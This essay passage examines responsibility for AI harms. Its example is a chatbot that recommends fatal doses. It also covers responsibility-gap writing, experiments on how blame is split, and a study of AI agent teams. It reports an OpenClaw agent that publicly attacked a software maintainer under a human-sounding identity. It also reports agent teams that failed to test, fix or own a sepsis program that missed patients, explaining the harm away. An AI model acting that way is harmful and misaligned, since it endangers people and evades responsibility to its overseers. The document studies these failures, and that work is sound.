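The analogy with Boeing is strongest when a tester described and reproduced a particular dangerous behaviour before release, and weakest when nobody had seen the behaviour by then.

### A tester, a manager and a release

Suppose a company is about to update its chatbot. A tester notices that the new model sometimes recommends far too high a dose when a user asks about one after mentioning several medicines over a long conversation. This happens in 6 of 200 trial conversations, and the old model never does it. The tester files a report. On the company's standard set of medical questions, the new model gets 96 percent right and the old one 94 percent. The manager in charge reads the report, decides that the scores matter more, and releases the model on schedule. Two weeks later a user takes an overdose on the model's advice and dies.

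The average can be good despite the dangerous behaviour. If one conversation in 10,000 is of the kind the tester tried, a fault in 3 percent of those conversations is too rare to affect the average. But if users have 100 million conversations a week, 10,000 will be of that kind, and about 300 of those will contain a dangerous dose.

The new model makes fewer medical mistakes overall, so the manager can reasonably argue that delaying it would expose users to more mistakes. But the test counts a misspelled drug name the same as a fatal dose. The company could also have kept most of the benefit by releasing the model with a temporary rule against giving doses in long conversations.

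The four kinds of responsibility then fall differently on the people involved. Suppose the board approved a safety policy but receives only average scores.

| | Blameworthiness | Answerability | Liability | Preventive duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | None | Must explain what the tests found and who received the report | Very unlikely | Test and report, which the tester did |
| Manager | Substantial, for releasing a known danger when a cheap precaution was available | Must explain why the scores outweighed the report | Possible, though the company would usually pay | Investigate or restrict the model, which the manager did not do |
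| Company | Substantial, if companies can be blameworthy | Owes the family and the public an account of its release process | Likely, though courts have little experience with such claims | Make sure that a specific danger can stop a release |
| Board | Some, if it should have noticed what the averages left out | Must explain how it supervised safety | Unlikely without bad faith, under rules like Delaware's | Set up a way for serious reports to reach it |

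The company's liability is the least certain part of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that existing liability law may not deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI, partly because harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice. The tester's report makes this case easier for the family, but it may also lead a company worried about lawsuits to prefer that its testers write less down.

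Changing one fact at a time shows which facts matter most:

- **The tester writes only that the model "feels off".** The manager no longer knows of a particular danger. The manager can still be to blame for not asking what felt wrong, but much less so than for releasing a known danger.
- **The tester stays silent after seeing a colleague dismissed for speaking up.** The tester now bears some blame, because a user's life was at stake. Fear is a partial excuse, and whoever gave staff reason to be afraid shares the blame.
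- **The report never reaches the manager, because the company forwards only scores.** The manager is in much the same position as Teal. Most of the blame moves to the people who designed the process, including the board if it knew how the process worked.
- **The chief executive has fixed the date and will not let the manager postpone it.** The manager must still pass the report up and object. If the chief executive reads it and insists, the chief executive bears most of the blame.
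- **The company withdraws the model after two days and nobody is hurt.** No family can claim damages, but the manager made the same decision on the same evidence and is just as much to blame for it.
- **The old model gives the dangerous dose in 8 percent of such conversations.** Releasing the new model makes users safer, so the manager is right to do it. The company may still be to blame for leaving the fault in both models.
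- **No reasonable test would have found the behaviour.** Nobody is blameworthy for the release, though the company still has to answer for it and may have to pay. Its duty to act on this danger begins with the first credible report from a user.

### The signer, the whole company or nobody

One view is that whoever signs the release should be responsible for it. A person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to read the testers' reports first. Having one person sign also prevents the evasion of responsibility that GM's committees allowed, and it helps to satisfy the tracing condition.

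But a signature does not prove that the signer could have intervened. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where a person is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. Such a person is likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, finds the same structure in the documentation it examined. A rule that the signer is responsible is therefore fair only if the signer sees the unfavourable results as well as the averages, has time to read them and can refuse to sign without being punished.

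Another view is that the company as a whole is responsible. Different teams choose the data, the rewards, the tests and the release date, so the danger may not be any one person's doing. The company also has the money to compensate victims and the power to change the process. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 AI risks. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible. The experts gave governance bodies similarly high ratings, and rated the people most exposed to the risks as only minimally to moderately responsible.

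That survey is about the duty to prevent harm, and it compares groups rather than individuals within a company, so it doesn't excuse the manager in the example. If the company alone were responsible, the manager could release a product known to be dangerous and leave the shareholders to pay for the harm.

A third group of writers argues that sometimes nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

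Nguyen and colleagues developed the idea further in August 2026. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable however hard people try. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability", and turned the conditions into 20 questions that an auditor could ask. They tried the questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library, after the volunteer rejected a change the agent had proposed. The agent used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set it up.

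The score of 17 exaggerates the problem. Some of the questions are about whether the AI system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences. The answer would be no for almost any present-day AI system, and this does not show that the humans involved are blameless. OpenClaw is also an extreme case, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike a commercial developer, which has executives, an address and a bank account, OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and a licence that disclaims liability.

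The framework also gives little support to a company that wants to claim nobody was responsible for a release. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale. At one end is the diffusion of responsibility inside an organization, which a company may be able to fix by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking what people do. The chatbot's release belongs at this end. At the other end is AI's inability to experience punishment or remorse, which no reform can remove. For that problem, they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault, or restricting where companies may use such systems.

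Other writers are more optimistic, even about the harder cases. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recognises an accountability gap around AI agents in high-stakes work but proposes actions to close it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Baum and colleagues argue for answerability regardless of fault, which is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to answer, but not to the claim that nobody is blameworthy.

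Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, and the deflationists. They also warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technique or law will fix everything. For instance, a company might produce a perfect explanation of why its chatbot recommended a fatal dose but still have nobody responsible for acting on the tester's report.

### How people divide blame between humans and AI

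Juries, managers and the public will have their own ideas about whom to blame, whether or not they are right. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, on how people assign responsibility. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The first member was always human, and the second was either human or an AI system. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants were not told which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 placed it all on the first member.

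| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility they rated | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own, as an imagined team member | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 4, as an observer | 601 in both parts | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
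| 4, as a team member | | Their own | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, people assigned the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when the partner was another person, even when they were judging themselves. In the first study, participants with an AI partner took more of the responsibility than those with a human partner, but still slightly less than half.

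Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see AI as less autonomous. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted for about 44 percent of the effect, so other causes probably matter too. They found no support for one alternative explanation, that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth. A separate test found no support for the idea that people were reacting to the AI's apparent lack of a mind.

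These results suggest that the nearest human may get extra blame when AI is involved, but they do not show who deserves blame or whom people would blame at an AI developer. The scale had only two ends, so participants could not blame the bank, its managers or the company that built the AI, while a juror in the chatbot example could choose among the tester, the manager, the company and the user. The experiments also used imaginary mistakes at a bank, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

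### When AI agents do the work

AI companies increasingly give work, including software work, to teams of AI agents. If a whole team overlooks a danger, there may be no tester's report for a manager to read. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams served business goals better but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), by a group with several of the same members, investigated why.

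In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not achieve both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases. Catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

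A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not talk to one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 and 1 with the remaining two.

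The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the program and treated the harm as somebody else's task or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

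They then tried several remedies. On the sepsis task, three of these did not close the gap: having agents review one another's work, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and requiring coders to pass concerns to the manager agent. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better, raising the safety score by an average of 26 points over an ordinary team, though it did not work equally well with every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document that the manager agent wrote at the start, setting out what the finished system had to achieve. This raised the score by 32 points.

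The safety lead had the job of looking at the whole system and the power to change it. At Boeing, the engineers who asked about faulty data had neither, and Teal had the power but not the information. The comparison is only suggestive, because the safety lead's case comes from simulated tasks performed by Claude agents, not people with careers and salaries.

The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had ended, so hindsight could have biased its labels, as it does the judgments of human investigators. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the model to quote evidence from the transcripts.

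Naming an agent as safety lead may make a team safer, but responsibility stays with the people who set up the team, because an agent cannot pay damages or owe a victim's family an apology. Baum and colleagues argue that these people cannot review every action an agent takes without losing the benefit of using one. They recommend setting rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask a human, then inspecting its records afterwards and improving the rules. Researchers have published evidence that teams of agents can neglect safety-critical work, so a manager who assigns them such work without checking the finished product now has less excuse.

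Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents come from different companies. The legal writer Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out that one company's agent may divide a request among specialised agents built by others, while the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent. It is natural to look first to the company that combined the agents, but it may know little about how the others' agents work.

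### What laws and commitments require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on the company. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, update those who do so each month on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

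This would have helped at Boeing if, as shareholders alleged, the board had no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints. But the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk in the tester's report about medicine doses would almost certainly not meet that definition, even if the chatbot's advice eventually harmed hundreds of people, because it would harm them one at a time.

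On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on the safety of advanced AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and includes safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

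*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

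A board committee and an auditor could both help in the chatbot example, but only if someone shows them the tester's report as well as the average scores. It is also unclear whether the controls would cover that kind of danger. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December meeting, notes that the signatories have not fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. Until they do, a company can meet its deadline and still not monitor the danger its testers worry about most.

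*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed at the time, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public. But because companies have no common standard for which AI risks to report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has overlooked a risk it doesn't mention.

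Members of Congress have proposed several bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. The six companies have promised to meet the accord's deadlines, but missing one would not be illegal.
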